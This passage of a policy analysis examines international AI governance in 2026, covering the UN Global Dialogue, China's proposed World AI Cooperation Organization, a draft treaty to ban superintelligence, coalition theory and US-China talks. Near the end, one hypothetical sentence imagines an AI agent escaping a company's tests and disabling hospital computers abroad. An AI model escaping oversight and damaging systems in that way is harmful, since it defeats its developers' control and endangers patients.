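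The split also bears on how well governments look after their people's interests. They may do it badly, asking for data centres when their people want protection. Or the companies, academics and campaign groups that write to the UN may be a poor sample of the people affected, since a villager with no reliable electricity might well side with the government. The consultation can't show which explanation is right, and a survey of the public in many countries would be a better guide than either ranking.

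### What governments asked for in September 2026

Two months later, AI was a major theme of the General Assembly's annual debate, where each state gives a speech. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries had mentioned AI, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Bangladesh's foreign minister put the number at 128 delegations, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). On either count, about two-thirds of the UN's members mentioned AI.

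Barbados demanded rules that "every State has had the opportunity to shape." The Dialogue would meet that demand only if a chance to speak before the rules are made is enough. In the Security Council that week, DR Congo's foreign minister seemed to want more, objecting to norms that developing countries had no adequate part in creating.

The speakers whom Jahangir and Hendrix quote wanted a say in the rules but disagreed about what the rules should do. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI and said a common legal framework was long overdue. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models according to its own priorities, which is hard to combine with an international limit on training. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that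 began in the G7. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits.

Nigeria's speech about "paranoia" opposed a risk-first approach most strongly. The vice president acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war but pointed to what it could do for health care, education and farming. His argument has some basis in the all-affected principle, because a slowdown would affect people who go without better medical care as a result, and there may be more of them in Nigeria than in countries with good hospitals. But they would also be among the victims of a catastrophe, and a safety rule that applied only to the few largest training runs might delay very little that a Nigerian clinic needs.

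Jahangir and Hendrix chose a handful of governments from outside the West and China, so their collection can't show how many states hold each view. It does show that a single text would have trouble satisfying all of these governments. Türkiye wants a treaty, while Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. To get both to sign, drafters would have to write something vague or let states opt out of the parts that matter.

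### China's alternative: the World AI Cooperation Organization

States that want access before safety can also turn to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened. It will be an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026). The agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to safe, fair and beneficial AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to the Chinese state media report *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*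 (Xinhua, 2026).

Neither report gives a date for the agreement to enter into force, so WAICO had founding members in July 2026 but may not have been operating.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposal with 14 other AI governance initiatives a month before the signing. They scored each initiative's membership breadth from 0, for a closed club, to 1, for a body open to every state. They also scored its normative orientation, or main purpose, by rating how much its founding text emphasized several themes, then adding the ratings for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting those for rights and safety. A negative score therefore indicates a focus on rights and safety.

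| Initiative | Who can join, as Guey and colleagues coded it | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| OECD AI Principles | States that meet a capability test | 0.50 | −1.0 |
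| BRICS statement on AI governance | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | 0.33 | −2.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | States that share certain values | 0.30 | −1.5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing multilateral organization combined open membership, without a test of values, with an agenda centred on development. The Dialogue is as broad as WAICO but puts human rights alongside development.

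The scoring counts three themes in one direction and two in the other, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1. UNESCO's score may therefore mean only that its recommendation covers all five themes. The paper reports no test of whether different people would assign the same scores. Four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored WAICO, which did not yet exist, from China's statements about it. Still, the overall pattern is probably right, since few readers of the EU AI Act and the BRICS statement would place them close together.

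In the table, every body open to all states scores zero or above, and most of the smaller bodies score below zero. This fits the Dialogue's consultation, where governments put capacity first. But the BRICS statement has the same score as WAICO despite its narrow membership, so wide membership is not the only thing that can push safety down the agenda. Who the members are seems to matter at least as much as how many there are.

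A full list of WAICO's founders appears in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. A car and technology website is a weak source, but the list has the expected 29 countries and includes all six that Xinhua names. The founders it lists include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Cuba, Serbia and ten African states, among them Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize said that WAICO had few African members. The ten on the list are about a third of the founders but less than a fifth of Africa's 54 states.

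Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would appeal mainly to developing countries and overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, a body formed mostly by rich democracies. The list of signatories supports this prediction. No G7 country signed, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belonged to both bodies.

WAICO is open to every state, but fewer than one in six joined at the start. Leaving minerals aside, China is the only founder on even the loose list of capability holders. The other 28 are in a body where one member has the models, the headquarters and much of the money that the rest hope to share. WAICO satisfies the all-affected principle better than the G7 does on paper, but it could leave its other members as dependent on one capability holder as the world would be on a few under a group of five. Much will depend on who pays and who decides, which Guey and colleagues found undefined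 in June. Several participants in the Brookings discussion called the launch an exercise in optics.

### Whether talk leads to rules

Before the first session, Bąk and colleagues objected that the Dialogue could produce talk and no rules, warning of a well-attended "symbolic event" that few would act on. They wanted the Geneva session to end with a short list of workstreams, named people responsible for them and a reporting cycle. One workstream, on catastrophic risk, would have a regionally balanced membership and a mandate to commission technical assessments. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence contain nothing of this kind.

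The record of similar forums supports the objection. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that governments still make the decisions in AI forums that admit companies and civil society, and that their agreements are soft law, which is not legally binding. Chatham House adds that the UN bodies lack funding and enforcement power and are exposed to US-China rivalry.

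Defenders reply that the Dialogue builds consent for later rules, because states that have discussed a problem for several years and heard the same evidence from the Panel will be more willing to accept a rule, even one that somebody else drafts. Many of the states that pushed for the Dialogue value its legitimacy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. No other platform lets every country take part. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) agrees that this gives the Dialogue legitimacy but warns that including every country also makes it harder to agree on anything of substance.

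The reply depends on whose consent a rule needs. Limits on frontier training need the consent of Washington and Beijing above all, and a forum where Washington takes part at working level does little to secure it. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) is more hopeful, noting that international nuclear inspection looked just as unlikely in 1953, four years before the nuclear agency began work. But PassBlue attributes the agency's creation to the two rival powers deciding they would rather see each other's programmes, an explanation that gives no role to the consent of other states.

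Wide consent matters more for rules that many governments must carry out, such as those on reporting serious incidents, checking who rents data centres or stopping chips at ports. A government that had no part in making a rule has less reason to spend money enforcing it. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI, because the Dialogue has not yet produced any rules.

The UN's next steps are mixed evidence. On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Gill had said beforehand that the aim was to find practical ways to cooperate without imposing a single model. At the close, Guterres called on states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He also wanted credible independent oversight, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI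 safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). The framework had therefore got as far as a call for talks, from a secretary-general due to leave office five weeks later. The UN-supported network for capacity-building, by contrast, already had 27 centres in five regions.

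## A draft treaty led by two powers: the case for the smallest coalition that works

The Global Dialogue gives every state a voice but has no power to make rules. A draft treaty from November 2025 has nearly the opposite design, with two governments in charge of rules for the whole world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it describes as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organization, believe that developers are not on course to make such a system safe and that it could well cause human extinction.

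No government has taken up the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The draft still merits close study because it turns the principle that the states with the capability should make the rules into clauses that specify who would hold which powers.

### Who would hold which powers

Under the draft, parties would prohibit any AI training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would not. The ceiling is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations to train its V3 model.

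Training needs chips, so the draft would also bring every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run continuously for about two years to reach the training ceiling.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a Technical Body, whose staff would coordinate the monitoring. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the Technical Body.

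| | United States and China | Other parties | States outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the treaty | Both must agree | May send recommendations | No role |
| Limits on training and research | Must obey | Must obey | Risk sanctions, sabotage or attack if they pursue superintelligence |
| Approving a mid-sized training run | Inspectors from both must approve it, in any member country | Must admit the inspectors | No role |
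| Inspecting a suspected site | Either can block the inspection | May request one | May receive requests for information |
| Buying AI chips | Yes, with tracking | Yes, with tracking | Usually no |
| Regular budget | Pay all of it | Pay nothing | Pay nothing |

Joining the treaty is much easier than joining the Council. Scher and colleagues want as many states as possible to become parties, but adding a Council member would change the governance structure, which requires an amendment that both the United States and China agree to. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, but leave negotiators to decide which ones. The Council could also invite selected parties to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, without giving them a vote.

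The proposal for Taiwan, which could not easily sign the treaty, is to copy its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every party would have to find all its larger chip clusters and put them in facilities that inspectors could reach. Each party would then update a register of them every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, such as work on more efficient training methods or better AI chips, and set up an agency to penalize people who did it. All parties would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against states outside the treaty.

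Most of the power to inspect would belong to the two Council members. A mid-sized training run in Brazil, for example, could not start until inspectors for the United States and China were on site and had approved it in writing. The two governments would also interview researchers in other countries and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have 24 hours to grant access. But a challenge inspection would need consensus in the Council, so the United States could block one in Texas and China could block one in Guizhou, while Brazil could only object to particular inspectors.

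The two powers would watch each other mainly through their own satellites and intelligence services, which they would also use to check that the other parties keep to the agreement. The Technical Body would have to pass both powers everything it learned, and the draft gives no other party the right to receive all of it.

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that no agreement would work without both the United States and China, so the decision-making should reflect their power. They also argue that the treaty will respond faster to changes in the technology if few governments have to agree to each revision.

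They think the halt has to cover every country to work. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China would probably gain a couple of years before somebody else did. The two leaders would therefore use inducements and pressure to bring the other countries in.

### Naím's rule

This reasoning belongs to a tradition called minilateralism, negotiation among a few chosen states instead of all of them. Miles Kahler, who studies international political economy, coined the word in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021), and the journalist Moisés Naím later popularized it. In his 2009 *Foreign Policy* article *Minilateralism*, Naím argued that governments should give up trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest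 possible impact" on a particular problem.

Taken literally, the rule's two goals are incompatible, since adding another country will usually add some impact. A commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2013) gives a more workable version, the smallest number of countries necessary for a major change. Negotiators would decide how much change they need and then count the countries required to produce it. This is close to the idea of a minimum effective coalition.

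Naím called the result a "magic number" and estimated it for several problems. It was about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters accounted for 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. For trade he proposed the G20, which accounted for 85% of the world economy. For nuclear proliferation he proposed 21 countries, including the nuclear powers and others with an interest in nuclear weapons.

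Naím's group for HIV/AIDS was the 19 countries with nearly two-thirds of the deaths. For African poverty he wanted about a dozen countries, made up of the main donors and the neediest African states. Both groups include countries because the problem affects them badly. His method therefore doesn't always favour the states that hold the capability, because it selects whichever states have to act, and these may be the victims. For frontier AI, it includes the United States and China, but whether it includes anyone else depends on what the rule requires of other countries.

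Naím expected the countries left out to call his approach undemocratic. He replied that small deals should be open to any country willing to follow the rules, and that larger deals could build on these. The Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead* (2013) summarizes the blunter argument that an undemocratic agreement on something as important as climate change is better than none.

### When a coalition pays for itself

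A simple model from economics shows how small a coalition can be. Suppose that each state gives up *c* by complying with a rule, and that its compliance gives every state a benefit *b*. If *k* states comply, each of them gains *k* × *b* − *c*. They at least break even when *k* × *b* is at least *c*, so the smallest such *k* is the minimum size of the coalition. For AI, *c* might be profits and military advantages, and *b* the reduction in danger.

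Suppose *c* is 10 and *b* is 4. A state that complies alone receives 4 and gives up 10, so it loses 6. Two complying states each receive 8 and still lose 2. Three each receive 12 and have a net gain of 2, so *k* is 3.

A fourth state already receives 12 from the other three and pays nothing. If it joined, it would receive 16 and pay 10, which leaves 6, so it does better outside. The same is true of a fifth state or a tenth. But if one of the original three left, the other two would lose by complying and would stop, so the state that left would end up with nothing instead of 2.

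Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved a general version of this result. He called such treaties self-enforcing. They hold together without any authority above the states because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Outsiders do better than members, so each state would like the treaty to exist without having to join it.

In the model, such a treaty may also achieve little. The table gives results for an imaginary world of ten identical states, with *c* fixed at 10.

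| Benefit *b* | Members (*k*) | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Total gain with *k* members | Total gain if all ten comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | No outsiders | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 90 | 300 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | 18 | 160 | 800 |

Barrett concludes that states can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. A treaty needs every state to join before it benefits its members if compliance is barely worthwhile, but only two if compliance is very valuable, and in that case the world misses four-fifths of the possible gain. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) had already found that treaties of this kind do little when many countries share a resource.

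The model therefore only partly supports a treaty between two powers. It explains why a small group might hold together, but that group may be much smaller than the one needed to solve the problem.

### Making it costly to stay out

Penalties can change the result. In the worked example, a state loses 6 by joining the first three, so any penalty on outsiders above 6 would bring it in. Barrett's example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Its parties restricted trade with non-parties, which made staying out costly and stopped producers from moving to a country that had not signed.

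The draft treaty would use AI chips in a similar way. Parties could buy them, subject to tracking, while sellers would normally have to refuse anyone else. Access to chips would probably be enough to persuade most governments to join, since they would give up little by accepting the ceiling. The model's assumption that all states are alike is least accurate here, because complying would require an enormous sacrifice from the United States and China and a fairly small one from Uruguay. The hardest governments to persuade would be those in between, such as France or Saudi Arabia, which might hope to catch up while the leaders stood still.

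A penalty works only if the members would impose it. Barrett's repeated version of the model shows that a large group may prefer to forgive a defector when punishment would hurt its own members too much. A ban on chip sales would cost the companies that make and sell chips a lot of money. But *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides on later work by Barrett, shows that a trade ban can have a tipping point. Once enough countries have joined, the others lose so much trade by staying out that they prefer to join too.

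The United States and China could not impose a chip ban without Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, the other three states on the strict list of capability holders.

Barrett also assumes that every state can see what the others do. This roughly holds for factories that make refrigerants, but less so for training runs in closed buildings. Much of the draft therefore deals with inspections, which need the cooperation of whoever controls the building.

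### Harms that add up and harms that one state can cause

Greenhouse gases are an additive harm because each country's emissions add to a global total. If the 20 largest polluters in Naím's figures halved their emissions, the world total would fall by 37.5% even if no other country acted. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* recommends negotiating with about twenty of the largest emitters for similar reasons. Climate diplomacy has other complications, but in principle a few large emitters can achieve most of the reduction, and a small country that stays out does little damage.

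With a weakest-link harm, everyone's safety depends on the least careful party. Smallpox could return to any country as long as it survived in one, so eradication had to succeed everywhere. Locusts are a milder case. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* notes that a country has little reason to control them at home if its neighbours do not.

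Scher and colleagues treat superintelligence as an extreme weakest-link harm. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but they argue that it might not survive a single failure with superintelligence. If they are right, the smallest effective coalition must include every state where somebody could build superintelligence.

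That number can change as capability spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable state outside a rule has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and that members pose no risk. If there are five capable states and four join, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 41% to 10%. If capability then spreads to 20 states and only the same four are members, the chance is 81%, compared with 88% without the rule. The rule now barely reduces the danger, even though its members still comply.

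Several sources expect capability to spread. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and they would restrict research to slow this decline. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warn that systems capable of significant harm may become accessible to many actors. They suggest that governments might then explore controls on the inputs to AI.

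A weakest-link harm also changes the incentive to stay out, because a government that believed a defection would kill its own citizens would gain nothing by defecting. It would want to comply as long as the others did, which would leave a coordination problem that is much easier to solve than the free-riding in Barrett's model. This may be why Scher and colleagues are confident that leaders would act once they understood the risk.

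That confidence depends on governments agreeing about where the danger begins. The Ruhr University Bochum slides note that uncertainty about the threshold for a catastrophe can turn the problem back into one of free-riding. The uncertainty is severe for frontier AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. A government could persuade itself that one more training run was safe, and it might be right several times before a run produced a dangerous system.

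Not every harm from frontier AI depends on the weakest link. The harm from AI-assisted fraud is cumulative, so a rule that covered only the largest developers could reduce it a good deal. An engineered pandemic is closer to the smallpox case, because one badly guarded model could be enough to cause it. The smallest coalition that works for one rule may therefore be far too small for another.

### The states that must comply and the states that decide

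Barrett's model counts the states that have to comply with a rule, not those that should vote on it. Under the draft treaty, nearly every state would have to comply, but only two would decide.

If superintelligence is a weakest-link harm, the argument from effectiveness calls for a very large membership, so it cannot by itself justify a Council of two. The case for two must then rest mainly on speed. But in urgent cases, the draft already lets the head of the Technical Body immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days, or longer if the Council approves. A Council of fifteen could meet within that time to decide whether to extend the change.

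Speed is a good reason to limit vetoes, but a weaker reason to limit voting members. If each new Council member received a veto, the treaty would become harder to change with every addition. But the Council could grow without new vetoes if the United States and China kept theirs and other members voted by majority.

The draft also fails the all-subjected principle, the narrower of the two tests from democratic theory. Amendments would take effect as soon as the two Council members agreed, so Japan or Kenya could be bound by obligations it had never voted on. Defenders can reply that each state would know about the amendment clause when it joined and could leave if it disliked the results. That is fair for treaties in general, but leaving this one would be unusually hard. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment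 for making advanced chips. Consent counts for less under these terms, especially since a state that refused to join would lose access to the technology.

States that never joined would have the strongest complaint. The draft allows any party, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities in a country that is trying to build superintelligence, even if that country has not signed. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they extend to pre-emptive action.

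*Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that Naím and his critics had all but ignored questions of legality. The objection is much more serious when the small group claims a right to use force. A treaty binds only its parties, so their agreement not to treat such an attack as aggression would not settle the matter for a country that never signed. The other parties might accept the attack, but its legality would depend on a contested reading of the UN Charter or on authorization by the Security Council.

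### What outsiders can do to a small coalition

If the United States and China limited training only on their own territory, a company could escape the limits by moving to a third country, as the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals might have done. The risk would then move to places with less experience managing it.

Force and intelligence can only partly replace a host government's cooperation. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100. Finding clusters that small requires searching sales records, questioning technicians and entering buildings, which in practice is work for the local police. The two powers might frighten a reluctant government into signing, but they would find it much harder to make its officials search carefully.

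Scher and colleagues reasonably reply that parties would be free to buy and use chips, while outsiders would not. That gives a government a continuing reason to cooperate, because the Council could require a party that broke the rules to give up hardware. The incentive would be weakest for states that already had enough chips or could make their own. It would also weaken if the United States and China stopped acting together, since a government under pressure from one would naturally look to the other for protection.

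### Lax rules for the members

A small group that regulates itself may be too lenient. Ho and colleagues observe that opponents of AI regulation already cite national competitiveness, and that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states reluctant to regulate it adequately. On a Council of two, both members would feel this pressure, and neither would represent a country that bore the risk without the profits.

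The draft gives the two powers several ways to weaken its controls on themselves. Either could stop a challenge inspection on its own territory. The Technical Body could authorize exceptions to the ceiling for activities it considered safe, and these would stand unless a Council member objected. If the head of the Technical Body tightened a limit in an emergency, either power could let the change lapse after 30 days by withholding its approval.

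The best reply is that the two members are rivals. Neither wants the other to pull ahead, so each would watch the other closely, and both would have to agree to loosen the limit. Scher and colleagues argue that the need for consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it. This is convincing as a safeguard against cheating by one side, but much less so if both want a looser limit, which they might, since both have companies that would profit from it.

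The two powers might also both want to keep other countries out of the chip industry. Under the draft, even a party to the treaty could not buy equipment for making AI chips unless the whole Council agreed. The stated reason is that a state might join, build factories and then leave, which is a real danger. But the same clause would let early holders entrench themselves, using their membership to keep their privileges and exclude others.

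An undemocratic agreement may still be better than none. If the realistic alternative is no limit on frontier training, people in Bangladesh may be safer under a flawed limit set by Washington and Beijing. But this holds only if the limit reduces the danger and doesn't block a better arrangement later. Under the draft, both conditions would depend on those two governments.

Naím's answer was that others could join later, but they would join on terms the first group had set. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible sequence that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, a step far more ambitious than anything in the two governments' 2026 talks. Other states would make voluntary disclosures and commitments along the way. The verification methods the two powers had tested on each other would then become the basis for the wider treaty.

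Once the treaty was in force, the other parties could each send a representative to the division that decides which research to restrict, although the Council could veto the division's decisions. All parties could also attend a review conference every three years, but the draft gives the conference no power to make amendments.

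## The US-China talks of 2026

In 2026 the United States and China held talks on AI without other countries, but with a much narrower agenda than the draft treaty's. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Both governments confirmed that they would hold a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. American officials described further agreements that do not appear in China's published accounts.

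### From Beijing to Washington

After Trump's visit in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He added that the two countries, as the leading AI powers, needed to work together so that AI would serve the common welfare of the international community.

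Trade negotiators took on much of the work of the AI talks. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai attributed this to the trade teams' frequent meetings and fairly stable channel. They expected it to shift the talks towards trade-related questions such as export controls. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

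Each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides agreed to set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but refers to "super intelligence", or SI. Trump now uses this term for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not specifically about superintelligence in the draft treaty's sense.

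The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The Chinese list still uses "AI".

### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted them to alert each other directly to serious incidents, and warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

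The exchange on testing was the most substantial of these plans. Developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco could both overlook the same dangerous capability, and better tests would help each of them find it. But best practices are general methods, and Bessent did not promise that either government would see a particular model's test results.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out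 that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, according to the Chinese ministry's account, but that account includes no specific safety mechanism.

Trump told the same APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching. But he also told NBC that he and Xi both thought minimal safeguards would be a good thing, Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports. Asked what these would involve, he said they had not gone into definitions.

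The next day, at the White House, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details on what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Trump's statements are consistent if he would accept limits that he and Xi set but reject limits from a larger body. At the press conference he also portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players and said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That position is close to the strictest version of the capability-holder principle. "Guardrails" may also have committed him to very little, since he had not defined the word.

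### The military understanding

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip and said competition over AI would not affect it.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent giving two descriptions of the agreement that differ in meaning. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then selected its own targets for six hours, this would break the first version but could comply with the second.

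Neither version specifies how much the human has to do, so an officer who approves each machine recommendation within two seconds could count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the understanding. But he said commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody clearly defined which decisions humans must make.

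### What both governments confirmed

The Chinese column of the table draws on the September list of results, the foreign ministry's comment on the new name and Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Another exchange in November | Agreed | Agreed |
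| Human control of AI in general | Bessent expected the two sides to share best practices | Xi said both countries should ensure it |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | Agreed | Attaches importance to the term but still uses "AI" |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected it | Not mentioned |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed on it | Not mentioned |
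| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said the leaders agreed on them | Not mentioned |

The confirmed items all date from September and concern communication. It is unclear whether officials held a separate exchange in November. The Korea Times took the phrase in the fact sheet as a reference to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

The last two rows of the table are less well supported than the rest. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied it, and it is consistent with Xi's general remarks about human control. Bessent may have been reporting a private assurance, or he may have presented those remarks as more definite than Xi intended.

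The leaders could have put the understanding in writing. The same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a declaration on strategic stability, international security, oil products and UN reform. In it they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." AI is not among the declaration's reported subjects.

### Limits, verification and warnings to other states

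Neither government accepted a limit on developing frontier AI. During the September summit, both leaders rejected calls from inside the American tech industry to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The nearest thing to a limit came from the US alone, when, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips through data centres abroad.

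The talks also produced no inspections or technical checks to verify that the parties are keeping to an agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military understanding. Monitoring would be hard even with goodwill on both sides, because an outside observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

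The published terms of the incident channel do not require the US or China to warn other countries. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the two countries to use the channel, or what they would tell each other. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's tests and disabled hospital computers in Indonesia, Washington might alert Beijing, but these terms would not require it to alert Jakarta.

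Outsiders could still benefit from the channel. If Chinese officials mistook an accident at an American laboratory for a deliberate cyberattack, they might retaliate, and the conflict could spread far beyond the two countries. A phone call that prevented this would protect people in Indonesia too. But that protection would be a side effect, and it would not cover incidents that the two powers had no reason to discuss.

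### How quickly two governments can agree

The United States and China took about four months after their May meeting to commit jointly to an incident channel and a dialogue. The UN took nearly two years after the Global Digital Compact to hold the first session of its Global Dialogue. The comparison favors the two powers, because the Global Dialogue has met and the channel may still be only a promise. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

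The two governments also chose subjects on which it was easy to agree. A channel requires each side to give up almost nothing and gives it some protection against the other's mistakes, so it needs little trust and no enforcement. A ceiling on training would require both countries to give up a great deal, so their quick agreement on a channel is poor evidence that they could agree on a ceiling.

The AI talks survived a dispute over chip rules. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the new rules and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, but two days later Xi called for coordination on AI safety. This is a point in favour of small groups, because two governments can keep a disagreement in one area from ruining modest cooperation in another, at least while their leaders want good relations.

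The Cold War gives some reason to expect more. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most nuclear tests that August. However, they had already been negotiating about tests for years, and each wanted something from a ban. In 2026, the American government was treating AI as a race that one side would win. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage. If he is right, the United States would have little interest in limits that bind both countries equally.

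### Other governments and the Miami summit

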